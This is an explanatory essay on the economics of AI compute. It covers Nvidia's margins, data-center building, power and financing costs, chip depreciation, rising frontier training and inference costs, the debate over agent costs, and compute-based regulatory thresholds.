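Competition from Google, Amazon and AMD could in principle make AI chips much cheaper without any technical progress. A cloud company with a good chip of its own will not pay Nvidia more than it would cost to do the same work on that chip. Google and Amazon already get several times as much performance per dollar from their own chips as from an H100.

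Competition has not yet reduced Nvidia's margin. The margin rose by 1.4 percentage points in the year to October 2026, while the company's data-center revenue more than doubled. Nvidia expects the margin to decline, but attributes this to memory, not rivals. One reason may be that many AI programs run best on Nvidia's chips, and customers would have to adapt them to use a rival's. Another may be that rivals need the same scarce inputs. If Google orders more TPUs, it has to bid for HBM and packaging that Nvidia also wants. Nvidia might then earn less, but memory makers could earn more, and the average buyer of AI chips would save less than Nvidia lost.

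Nvidia has also reserved a great deal of supply. Its purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. At the October quarter's rate, Nvidia would need more than three years to sell products that cost that much to make, but it is growing fast and will use up the supply sooner. These commitments give suppliers a reason to expand, but in the meantime they leave less for competitors. If demand falls, Nvidia could end up with too many parts and would then have to cut prices.

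The possible savings from lower margins are large but limited. The price of a chip follows from its production cost and the seller's gross margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

For a product that costs $25 to make, this gives:

| Gross margin | Price | Equivalent progress at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $100 | |
| 60% | $62.50 | 1.2 years |
| 50% | $50 | 1.7 years |
| 30% | $36 | 2.6 years |

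Nvidia also has to pay for research and administration. In the October quarter, all its operating costs came to 33% of revenue. If it sold the same number of chips, it could therefore cut prices by about two-thirds before its operating profit disappeared. That would lower costs by less than three years of ordinary progress would. Prices could fall further if memory makers' margins also fell and made memory cheaper.

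As with the prices of AI models, such a cut can happen only once, because margins can fall only so far. Suppose competition pushed Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50% over five years, while the technology improved at the usual rate. Performance per dollar would grow 71% a year instead of 49%, then return to 49% once the margin stopped falling. Anyone who expected 71% growth to continue would overestimate performance per dollar by a factor of two after another five years.

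Competition might also make the technology improve faster. Rivals try new designs to win customers, and lower prices can increase sales, which under Wright's law leads to lower costs. These gains could continue after margins stop falling. But smaller profits would leave Nvidia less to spend on research, and its operating expenses, which include that research, grew 57% in the last year.

Margins can rise again, as memory makers' did in 2026. A later fall would make chips cheaper again, but it would only reverse the earlier increase.

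## What capital, buildings and electricity add

A company that buys an AI chip must also pay for the capital tied up in it, a building to house it and electricity to run it. The company recovers these costs only during the hours when someone uses the chip. Servers make up about 60% of the yearly cost of a large AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so even if servers were free, about 40% of the cost would remain.

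### From a purchase price to an hourly cost

An owner's cost for each hour of use is

hourly cost = (yearly capital charge + yearly running costs) ÷ hours used per year

The capital charge is the equal yearly payment that would repay the purchase price, with interest, over the life of the equipment. For a price P, an interest rate r and a life of n years,

yearly capital charge = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

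Suppose a chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network. This is reasonable for Blackwell hardware. The most-quoted price for a rack of 72 GB200 chips is $3 million, according to Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026). That is about $42,000 a chip, not counting the network that joins the racks.

At 8% interest over five years, the owner must recover $12,523 a year, or $1.43 for each of the year's 8,760 hours if the chip runs continuously. At 12% over three years, the owner must recover $20,817 a year, or $2.38 an hour. Most of the difference comes from the shorter life. The chip would cost $2.21 an hour at 8% over three years, but $1.58 at 12% over five.

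Equal payments are a poor fit for chips, because better new chips reduce the rent an old one can earn. If performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, that rent falls by a third each year in a normal market. To recover the same $50,000 over five years at 8%, the owner would have to charge $2.57 an hour in the first year and could charge only 52 cents in the fifth. Rapid progress therefore makes a new chip more expensive to own at first, because the owner has to earn back more of the money before better chips arrive.

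### Buildings, electricity and idle hours

Epoch AI has modeled the yearly cost of a US data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment, roughly the output of a nuclear power plant. A gigawatt can run about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at the ratio SemiAnalysis uses. Each chip draws about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, and cooling and other losses add 14%. At Epoch AI's electricity price of 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each chip costs about 20 cents an hour.

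The building and its power and cooling systems cost about $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, according to Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*, or $23,500 per chip. Buildings last much longer than chips, so Epoch AI counts only 13% of their price as a cost each year, against 24% for servers.

| Cost | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| Chip, server and network ($50,000, five years at 8%) | $1.43 |
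| Building, power and cooling systems | $0.35 |
| Electricity | $0.20 |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and other running costs | $0.07 |
| Total | $2.05 |

Epoch AI's own total of $8.5 million per megawatt per year works out to about $2.02 per chip-hour, though that total is based on the slightly older GB200.

These figures assume that the chip works every hour of the year. An idle chip saves some electricity, but the owner still pays for everything else. If idle chips used no power at all, the cost of each hour of actual use would be:

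| Share of hours used | Five years at 8% | Three years at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.05 | $3.00 |
| 80% | $2.51 | $3.70 |
| 60% | $3.28 | $4.87 |
| 40% | $4.83 | $7.20 |

If the hardware is written off over five years at an 8% cost of capital, a fall in use from 80% to 40% of hours adds $2.32 to the cost of each hour used. Keeping use at 80% but writing the hardware off over three years at a 12% cost of capital adds about half as much.

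A customer with a long lease bears this cost instead of the owner. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, describes developers who keep paying for rented servers that sit idle between training runs. One broker said that a well-known start-up had begun reselling its spare computing time, although it earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. Breakdowns also take chips out of use. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, puts the failure rate at about 9% a year, based on Meta's report on training Llama 3.

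### What a gigawatt costs to build

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. A report from the broker Bernstein gives a more detailed split of the building cost, as *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* relates:

| Part | Share of up-front cost |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 39% |
| Mechanical and electrical systems | about 33% |
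| Networking | 13% |
| General-purpose processors | 3% |
| Storage | 1–1.5% |
| Everything else | about 10% |

Bernstein attributes about 6% of the total cost to generators and turbines, 5% to transformers, 4% to backup power and 4% to cooling. Nvidia's gross profit accounts for about 29%, nearly as much as all the mechanical and electrical systems combined.

Other estimates give computing equipment a larger share of the up-front cost. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports a share of around 70% based on Epoch AI's figures and about 80% based on Bank of America's.

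The next generation will cost more per gigawatt. Young Liu, chairman of the server maker Foxconn, expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. A data center that size would hold 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, so the racks alone would cost $32 billion.

Compute could become cheaper even if the cost per gigawatt rises, because a gigawatt measures power, not work. Foxconn's figure is 24% higher than Epoch AI's, so each operation will need less up-front spending if Vera Rubin does more than 24% more work per watt than Blackwell. Nvidia has promised about ten times as much output per watt under ideal conditions.

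The two estimates differ more on electricity. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, which gives a bill of about $0.6 billion a year, while Foxconn expects $1.3 billion. Even if the equipment ran at full power all year with the same losses, Foxconn's bill would imply a price of 13 cents a kilowatt-hour, well above Epoch AI's 8.34 cents. But Foxconn also estimates that the hardware loses six times as much value each year as the power costs.

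### Which parts are getting more expensive

The price of an operation on a new AI chip has fallen by about a third a year since 2023, but the building that houses the chip has become more expensive. Groww gives a price of $7.7 million per megawatt for the building and its systems in 2020. The 2026 price of $11.3 million is 47% higher, an increase of 6.6% a year.

Land prices have risen fastest in the places data center companies want most. Data center land cost an average of $244,000 an acre in 2024, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield cited by Quartz (2026). Parcels of 50 acres or more cost 23% more than the year before. In two counties of northern Virginia, land that once sold for $300,000 an acre now sells for $2 to $3 million. Yet a thousand acres at the average price would cost $244 million, less than 1% of Epoch AI's $38 billion. At the Virginia prices, the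 share would be 5% to 8%.

Electrical equipment is scarce as well as expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, up from one year before the pandemic. The Information reports that GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, is raising prices and earning higher margins. Bernstein's cost breakdown implies that a data center would cost 11% more to build if transformers, generators and turbines all doubled in price.

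Better chips can outweigh these increases. Ho and colleagues use an estimate that the work GPUs do per unit of energy has doubled about every 2.7 years, or grown 29% a year. If a megawatt of building capacity costs 6.6% more each year but supports 29% more computing, its cost per operation falls by about a sixth a year, only half as fast as the cost of the chips themselves.

### Electricity prices and delays

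In the hourly estimate above, doubling the price of electricity would add 20 cents, or about 10%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also find that electricity matters less than people often assume. They model a 100-megawatt US data center over 12 years and value it at roughly $10 billion:

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
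| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |

A one-year delay is costly mainly because the owner loses a year of rent, and because money already spent on the site earns nothing in the meantime. By one estimate, a project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the US and 42 months in Germany. Many developers would rather pay for gas turbines on the site than wait for a cheaper grid connection.

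The ranking depends on a generous assumption about income. The model starts with a price of $10 per chip-hour, about what a B200 rented for at its peak in November 2026. Five-year contracts paid less than half that. At lower rents, a late opening would lose the owner less while the electricity bill stayed the same, so power costs would matter more, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge.

### How long a chip keeps its value

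Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The $6 billion difference is about ten times the annual electricity cost in Epoch's model. Nobody knows which lifespan is more realistic, because companies began buying AI chips in such large numbers only in 2023.

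In company accounts, depreciation usually spreads the price of equipment evenly over its expected life. A $50,000 purchase becomes an expense of $16,667 a year over three years, or $8,333 a year over six. The total is the same, but the longer period makes profits look higher in the early years.

Before the AI boom had fully begun, the large cloud companies lengthened the periods over which they depreciate servers. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly. CoreWeave went from five years to six in 2023, citing better hardware, software and data center design, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

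Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, charged in 2025 that the big technology companies were inflating their profits by depreciating their computing equipment over too many years. Rents for old chips rose in 2026, which seemed to weaken his argument. The rent for an H100 reached $3.28 an hour in September 2026, four years after the chip's release. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, called its computing equipment a durable and productive asset.

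The H100's rent is good evidence that a chip's working life is longer than three years. An owner makes money by running an old chip as long as its rent exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep, which is about 27 cents an hour even for the more power-hungry GB300. But much of the H100's rent was due to a shortage, and by late November The Information reported unsold servers and falling rates. No H100 will be six years old until 2028.

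Burry could also be right about profits even if every chip works for six years. If rents fell by a third each year, in line with the trend in performance per dollar, an owner would collect 77% of a chip's six-year rental income in the first three years but record only half of its cost as an expense. Profits would therefore look too high at first and too low later.

Scarce electricity can also shorten a chip's useful life. If a new chip does three times as much work per watt, an owner who can't get more power may replace old chips that still earn enough to cover their running costs. Whether this is profitable depends on the price of the new chips, and in 2026 many buyers couldn't get them quickly at any price.

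### Capital spending in 2026

The largest US technology companies were on course to spend about $670 billion in 2026, mostly on computing, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put worldwide data center spending at almost $1 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that US investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% of GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter.

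Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on equipment and property in the third quarter, more than the roughly $42.3 billion it took in from operations, according to 俊熹 (2026), in *芯片的大买主们，快没钱了？*. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over in its latest quarter.

The specialist clouds have much less cash to draw on. CoreWeave's operations brought in $679 million in the second quarter, while it spent $6.4 billion on equipment and property. Net interest cost it about $640 million, a quarter of its revenue. Huang said in October that such companies had plenty of demand but lacked working capital. Musk predicted that most of the 200 or more specialist clouds would fail or merge, though SpaceX competes with them for customers, which gives him an incentive to say so.

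### Loans secured on chips

Specialist cloud companies pay for much of their equipment with loans secured on the chips and on customers' rental contracts. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take over the chips and collect the rent.

The interest rate depends heavily on who has promised to pay. Cape Fear Advisors found these terms in company filings:

| Financing | Interest rate | Share of cost financed |
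|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, secured on a contract with Meta | 7% | |
| SpaceX lease, up to $51.3 billion | 8.28% | 85% |
| CoreWeave, August 2026, with its own guarantee | 11% | 70% |
| CoreWeave, July 2023, with its own guarantee | 15% | |

Financing $50,000 of equipment over five years costs $1.39 an hour at an annual rate of 7% and $1.70 at 15%, a difference of 31 cents. Borrowing became harder in the autumn. CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of about 9.7%, and by mid-October the yield had risen to about 15%, according to 俊熹. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reports that the Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates and that investors expected another increase.

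Lenders disagree with Nvidia about what the chips are worth. An investment manager quoted by 俊熹 said that banks usually assume a useful life of three to four years, while Nvidia believes its best chips can earn money for up to ten years. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) also found that banks and investors valued the chips below Nvidia's estimate. Actual loan terms fall between these estimates. SpaceX will repay the cost of each batch of equipment over 4.75 years, and CoreWeave repays its recent guaranteed loans in about four and a half. Both periods are well short of the six years over which CoreWeave depreciates its chips.

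A lender that seizes a cluster may also find it hard to run. If Musk's AI company xAI defaults on a $5 billion loan from 2025, the lenders can take over a cluster of 200,000 GPUs and rent it out. McNulty argues that the cluster's value would then depend on how well it works and whether the engineers who know it have stayed, neither of which a lender can easily check.

Nvidia has stepped in to make lenders more willing. In August it lined up half a dozen financial firms, including Blackstone, Apollo and Goldman Sachs, to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure, Campbell reports in *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia's $500 Billion Financing Pitch*. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* puts its support for specialist clouds at more than $170 billion. For some capacity, Nvidia promises the owner a minimum income in return for a share of revenue. This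 lowers the borrower's costs, but if rents collapse, Nvidia would have to pay out just as its own sales were falling.

The financing terms in company filings don't show a general cut from 80% to 50% in the share of a chip's value that lenders will finance. A report of such a cut circulated in November 2026, but its original source is unclear. CoreWeave's August loan covered 70% of chip costs, and SpaceX's lease, whose final terms came out on December 4, covers 85%. Weaker borrowers may well face harsher terms, since some banks asked for stronger guarantees in October before joining Nvidia's financing plan.

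If the report were true, it would reduce the number of chips companies could buy more than it would raise the hourly cost. Suppose equipment costs $50,000 per chip, lenders charge 9%, and shareholders expect a 20% return. Cutting the loan from 80% to 50% of the price raises the average cost of capital from 11.2% to 14.5%, which adds 13 cents to the hourly cost of each chip. But the borrower must put up $25,000 per chip instead of $10,000, so the same cash buys 60% fewer chips.

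### How far cheaper chips can lower the cost

If servers make up 60% of the yearly cost, a one-third fall in their price lowers the total by 20%. Similarly, Bernstein estimates that switching to racks built around custom chips, which carry lower profit margins than Nvidia's, saves only about 19% of the up-front cost of a data center.

The outlook is better when chips also do more work per watt, because each operation then needs less building and electricity. The figures below start from Epoch AI's 60% share and extend recent trends for five years:

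| Assumption | Cost per operation after five years | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Server cost alone, falling a third a year | 14% of today's | 33% |
| Total cost, with no gain in work per watt | 48% | 14% |
| Total cost, with 29% more work per watt each year | 19% | 28% |
| The same, with other costs per megawatt rising 6.6% a year | 23% | 25% |

Cheaper and more efficient chips could therefore lower the full cost of compute by about 25% to 28% a year if the trends hold, somewhat more slowly than the 33% for chips alone. This calculation is rough because it treats networking as part of the building, although networking costs depend more on the chips. It also assumes that server costs per gigawatt fall, while Foxconn's figures suggest they will rise with Vera Rubin. The cost per operation could still follow the trend if Vera Rubin's work per watt improves enough to offset that rise.

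The rate also depends on chips staying equally busy and borrowing costs staying the same. At five years and 8%, if an operator's chips went from working 80% of the time to 60%, each hour of use would cost 31% more, enough to cancel about ten months of progress.

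## Why the best models cost more while old abilities get cheaper

The full cost of a unit of compute may fall by about a quarter a year, but the companies that build the best models increase the amount they use much faster. The best models therefore cost more and more to build and run, while the abilities of last year's models get cheaper.

Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can happen with an example. If computation gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better score needs 100 times as much of it, the best result costs ten times more:

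change in the cost of the best result = growth in computation used ÷ growth in computation per dollar = 100 ÷ 10 = 10

An invented case shows how this looks over several years. Suppose each year's best model costs three times as much per task as the previous year's best, and the price of any ability falls tenfold a year once some model has reached it:

| Ability | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
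| Best of year 1 | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Best of year 2 | | $3 | $0.30 |
| Best of year 3 | | | $9 |

The cost of a fixed capability falls along each row, while the cost of the best model rises from $1 to $9 down the diagonal. A customer who always buys the best model pays nine times as much in year 3 as in year 1, but one who is content with year 1's abilities pays a hundredth as much.

### Training the best model

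The most detailed public accounting of training costs covers models released up to the end of 2023. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. For each model, they estimated the combined cost of electricity and the value the hardware lost during the final training run. This cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 was the most expensive at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million.

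The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the run, but it kept most of its value afterwards. Renting chips at cloud prices would have made training runs about twice as expensive on average, but would have hardly changed how fast their cost grew, at 2.5-fold a year.

For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of development. Chips and other computing hardware made up 47% to 64% of that cost, research staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. The staff figures include company shares, which are hard to value at a young firm. Without the shares, staff made up 19% to 33%.

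Training costs now seem to be growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year and that their cost grows 3.5-fold. At those rates, compute grows 125-fold in three years and cost grows 43-fold.

The record among known models has risen more slowly than that. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive final run in Epoch AI's database grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. This would put the record at about $400 million in 2023 dollars, and its growth at about twofold a year. Cottier and colleagues had projected a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. The database may be missing the most expensive runs, since outsiders can't estimate the compute behind every model.

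Developers have also limited the compute they use for final training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but probably used more compute to develop it when experiments are included.

### Experiments cost more than the final run

Before a developer commits to a large training run, its researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models that the company never releases. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining on a podcast that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it makes the large bet.

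*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated how much research spending on compute goes to final training runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed this spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations used to train each released model, the share of peak speed that the chips probably achieved, and a chip rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

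| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one family of video models and falls to about 12% without it. The figures also measure dollars, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so the final runs' share of operations was probably higher than their share of dollars.

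These shares cast doubt on part of the 2024 accounting. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. OpenAI's research spending in 2024 was more than ten times what it spent on final runs, although some of that research was for later models. If earlier models also needed more experiments than Cottier and colleagues assumed, hardware made up a larger share of those models' cost than they estimated, and staff a smaller share.

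Developers rarely publish what a single model cost, so an estimate for 2026 has to start from their total spending. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training. If that share holds, and final runs take between 9.6% and 22.6% of that half, OpenAI will spend $2.4 to $5.7 billion on the final runs of all its models and about $19 to $23 billion on the research and training that come before them.

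A follower can skip some of this work by learning from the leader's results, so matching a model should cost less than inventing it. But the saving is limited. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Z.ai also spend far more on experiments than on final training runs.

### Running the best model

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the best scores on three tests, which covered PhD-level science, competition mathematics and coding. The cost of running the record-setting model on a whole test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The trend is rough, because only five to seven models set a record on each test.

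The best models cost more to use because they process more tokens, not because each token costs more. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) compares model prices, and the most expensive model it lists for July 2026 is Claude Mythos 5, at $50 per million output tokens. GPT-3 cost $60 in 2021. An agent uses many tokens because it plans, uses a tool, reads the result and plans again, dozens of times, and may start over if it fails. In an extreme case that Gundlach and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

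Some of the progress on tests therefore reflects higher spending. To find out how much, Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast scores rose over time, then measured it again while holding the cost of the test fixed. They used the logit scale, on which a gain of 1.30 takes a model from 50% to 79% and a gain of 0.68 takes it from 50% to 66%:

| Test | Yearly gain | Yearly gain at fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
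| Science | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| Coding | 1.10 | 0.89 |

About half of the progress on the science test was associated with higher spending, compared with less than a fifth on the other two tests. In mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to test could match the performance of a model that had cost $1.00 to test about three months earlier.

The result for science covers all models that offered good value at the time. For the seven record setters alone, holding cost fixed made no difference to the yearly gain. This is weak evidence against the main result, because the group is small and its later models also cost more, so the method can hardly separate the effect of cost from that of date.

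### Toby Ord's argument that agents are getting more expensive

In December 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether people are mistaking expensive progress for useful progress. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures the longest tasks an agent can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" has grown exponentially for seven years. Over the same period, by Ord's figures, models grew 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold.

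Ord's measure is the hourly cost of an agent's work:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the agent's time horizon ÷ length of the time horizon

If the tasks agents can complete get three times longer each year and cost three times more, the hourly cost stays the same, and agents remain as competitive with people as before. If the cost grows faster than the length, the best agents still show what engineers can do, but they become too expensive to be practical.

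Ord read the costs off a METR chart of time horizons at different levels of spending. Each agent gives better value as spending rises to some point, after which extra spending brings diminishing returns. At their best-value points, Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the limits of their abilities, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. Agents with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence and warned that METR had estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from the price of an older one.

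In a companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that the cause will persist. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Ord compares increasing this training with letting a model write longer answers. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, 100 times more computation per answer raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the second gain is roughly half the first, training computation would have to grow 100-fold twice over, or 10,000-fold, to match the gain from longer answers.

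Ord concludes that most further gains from this method will need longer answers. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but someone must pay for a longer answer every time.

### Jean-Stanislas Denain's reply

In his reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that new abilities often have a high cost per use at first, but argues that the cost soon falls. Ord compared models that were the best available when they came out, so he left out how the price of an ability changes afterwards.

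Denain gives three reasons why old abilities get cheaper. Developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, later models need fewer steps to reach the same answer, and better chips and serving software make each step cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for about the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

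Denain estimates very roughly that the cost of a given AI ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If an AI could first rebuild a complex website for $50,000, then at the faster rate the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two, while at the slower rate it would cost $2,000 after two years.

He also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had only a few data points. In another study, scores rose more than twice as fast with extra computation under an improved training method as under a standard one. A gain of that size would close the gap Ord found, though the study used far less computation than OpenAI did.

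Denain acknowledges weak points in his own case. Small models that imitate large ones do especially well on standard tests but tend to be less reliable elsewhere, so the price of an ability in real work may fall more slowly than it does on tests. A model may also need some minimum size to act as a capable agent.

### What would settle the disagreement

The cost per task can rise because agents use more computation for the same job or because they take on bigger jobs. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that analysts should distinguish the two. A higher cost for a bigger job does not make AI less competitive, because a person would also charge more for it.

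*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, tests this with METR's data on individual tasks. For each model, it divides the cost of successful attempts by what a person would charge for the same work. On tasks near the model's time horizon, this ratio is about 3% for current frontier models and has not risen as time horizons have grown. Even for a company that will pay at most 1/32 of the human cost, the length of the tasks it can hand over has doubled about every three months.

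The analysis also finds a flaw in Ord's method. METR's chart shows the most an agent may spend on each task. To reach a time horizon of about an hour and a half, an agent needs some successes on tasks of four hours or more, so the limit must be high enough to allow them. Ord in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by an hour and a half. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10.

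Counting only successes makes agents look cheap, since they may succeed mainly on the easier tasks of a given length. Including failures raises the ratio for several reasoning models, but there is still no upward trend. The LessWrong analysis also covers more and newer models than Ord's, so it is better evidence on whether hourly costs are rising.

The answer matters even if Denain is right about falling prices. Suppose an ability gets ten times cheaper each year, but each year's new abilities start out three times more expensive, relative to human labor, than the previous year's. If the first year's abilities start at the price of human labor, they are affordable at once. The second year's take about six months to become affordable, and the third year's take almost a year. Practical use would then advance only about two-thirds as fast as record abilities do. If the starting price stays at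 a few percent of the human cost, as the LessWrong analysis suggests, there is no delay.

### A company that uses AI

If a company's task is settled, the relevant cost is that of a fixed level of capability. Many tasks do not need the newest model. Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* cites reports that small open-weight models, run on ordinary consumer hardware, are nearly as useful for coding as the best closed models of late 2025.

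Such a company can also decide when to start. If a job is worth $20,000 and AI can do it for $50,000, the company should wait about five months if the price falls tenfold a year, or seven months if it falls fivefold. The company loses more by waiting if a competitor is willing to pay the higher price now.

A company that keeps giving AI harder work has to keep paying for the best models. The research and consulting firm Gartner (2026) estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. If a company moves from a chatbot to an agent that uses 30 times as many tokens, and the price per token falls tenfold, each task still costs three times as much. Gartner also expects AI providers to keep part of their savings rather than pass them all on to customers. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the cost of the best answers keeps rising, only organizations with large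 budgets may be able to afford them.

### A laboratory racing for the lead

A laboratory that wants the best model can't wait for prices to fall, because a rival would get there first, so its budget follows the frontier cost. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year.

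Rising costs are sustainable as long as revenue keeps up. According to Parekh, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The figure then rose to about 58 cents in the third quarter because spending grew by about 75% while revenue grew 45%.

Falling prices for old abilities also put pressure on developers, who have to recover the cost of their research before competitors can match their models cheaply. More expensive answers also slow research, since reinforcement learning and testing require a model to produce huge numbers of them.

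### A government that sets rules by compute or cost

Some rules for AI apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations, such as 10²⁶. At first, only developers that can afford frontier training costs can exceed such a threshold, but more can do so as computation gets cheaper. On H100s running at 30% of peak speed and renting for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $190 million. If performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, the same run will cost about $26 million five years later. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ operations. On current trends, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

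A fixed threshold on training compute also covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less training. Longer answers have a similar effect. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, reasoning models do as well on some tests as ordinary models trained with ten times the compute. A model below the threshold can therefore match one above it if its user pays for enough computation per answer.

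That expense can limit who uses a powerful model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that if answers need rapidly growing amounts of computation, open-weight models become somewhat less important to regulators, because anyone can download such a model but few could afford to run it at full strength. On Denain's trend, this protection would be brief. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 to $40 in two years.

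A rule based on dollars must specify which spending counts. If it covers only the final run, it leaves out most of what a leading developer spends, and a developer could stay under the limit by moving work into earlier experiments. If it covers all research, it may apply to a company that runs many small experiments but never trains a large model. A fixed dollar limit would also allow ever larger runs as chips improve.

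## How far a cost curve can be extended

The cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations will fall from $190 million to $26 million in five years only if chips keep improving at their recent rate. Researchers have tested this kind of assumption on dozens of other technologies. Past trends are useful guides, but forecast errors grow quickly with time, and the records for AI chips and AI prices are very short.

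### Testing Moore's and Wright's laws on old data

Nagy and colleagues gathered yearly cost and output figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For every possible starting year, they fitted a rule to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This method, called hindcasting, gave them 37,745 forecast errors.

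"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" tested six rules for forecasting the cost of a technology. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based only on the current year's output did worse over short periods, which suggests that producers benefit from experience as well as scale. A rule that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that it was left out of the comparison.

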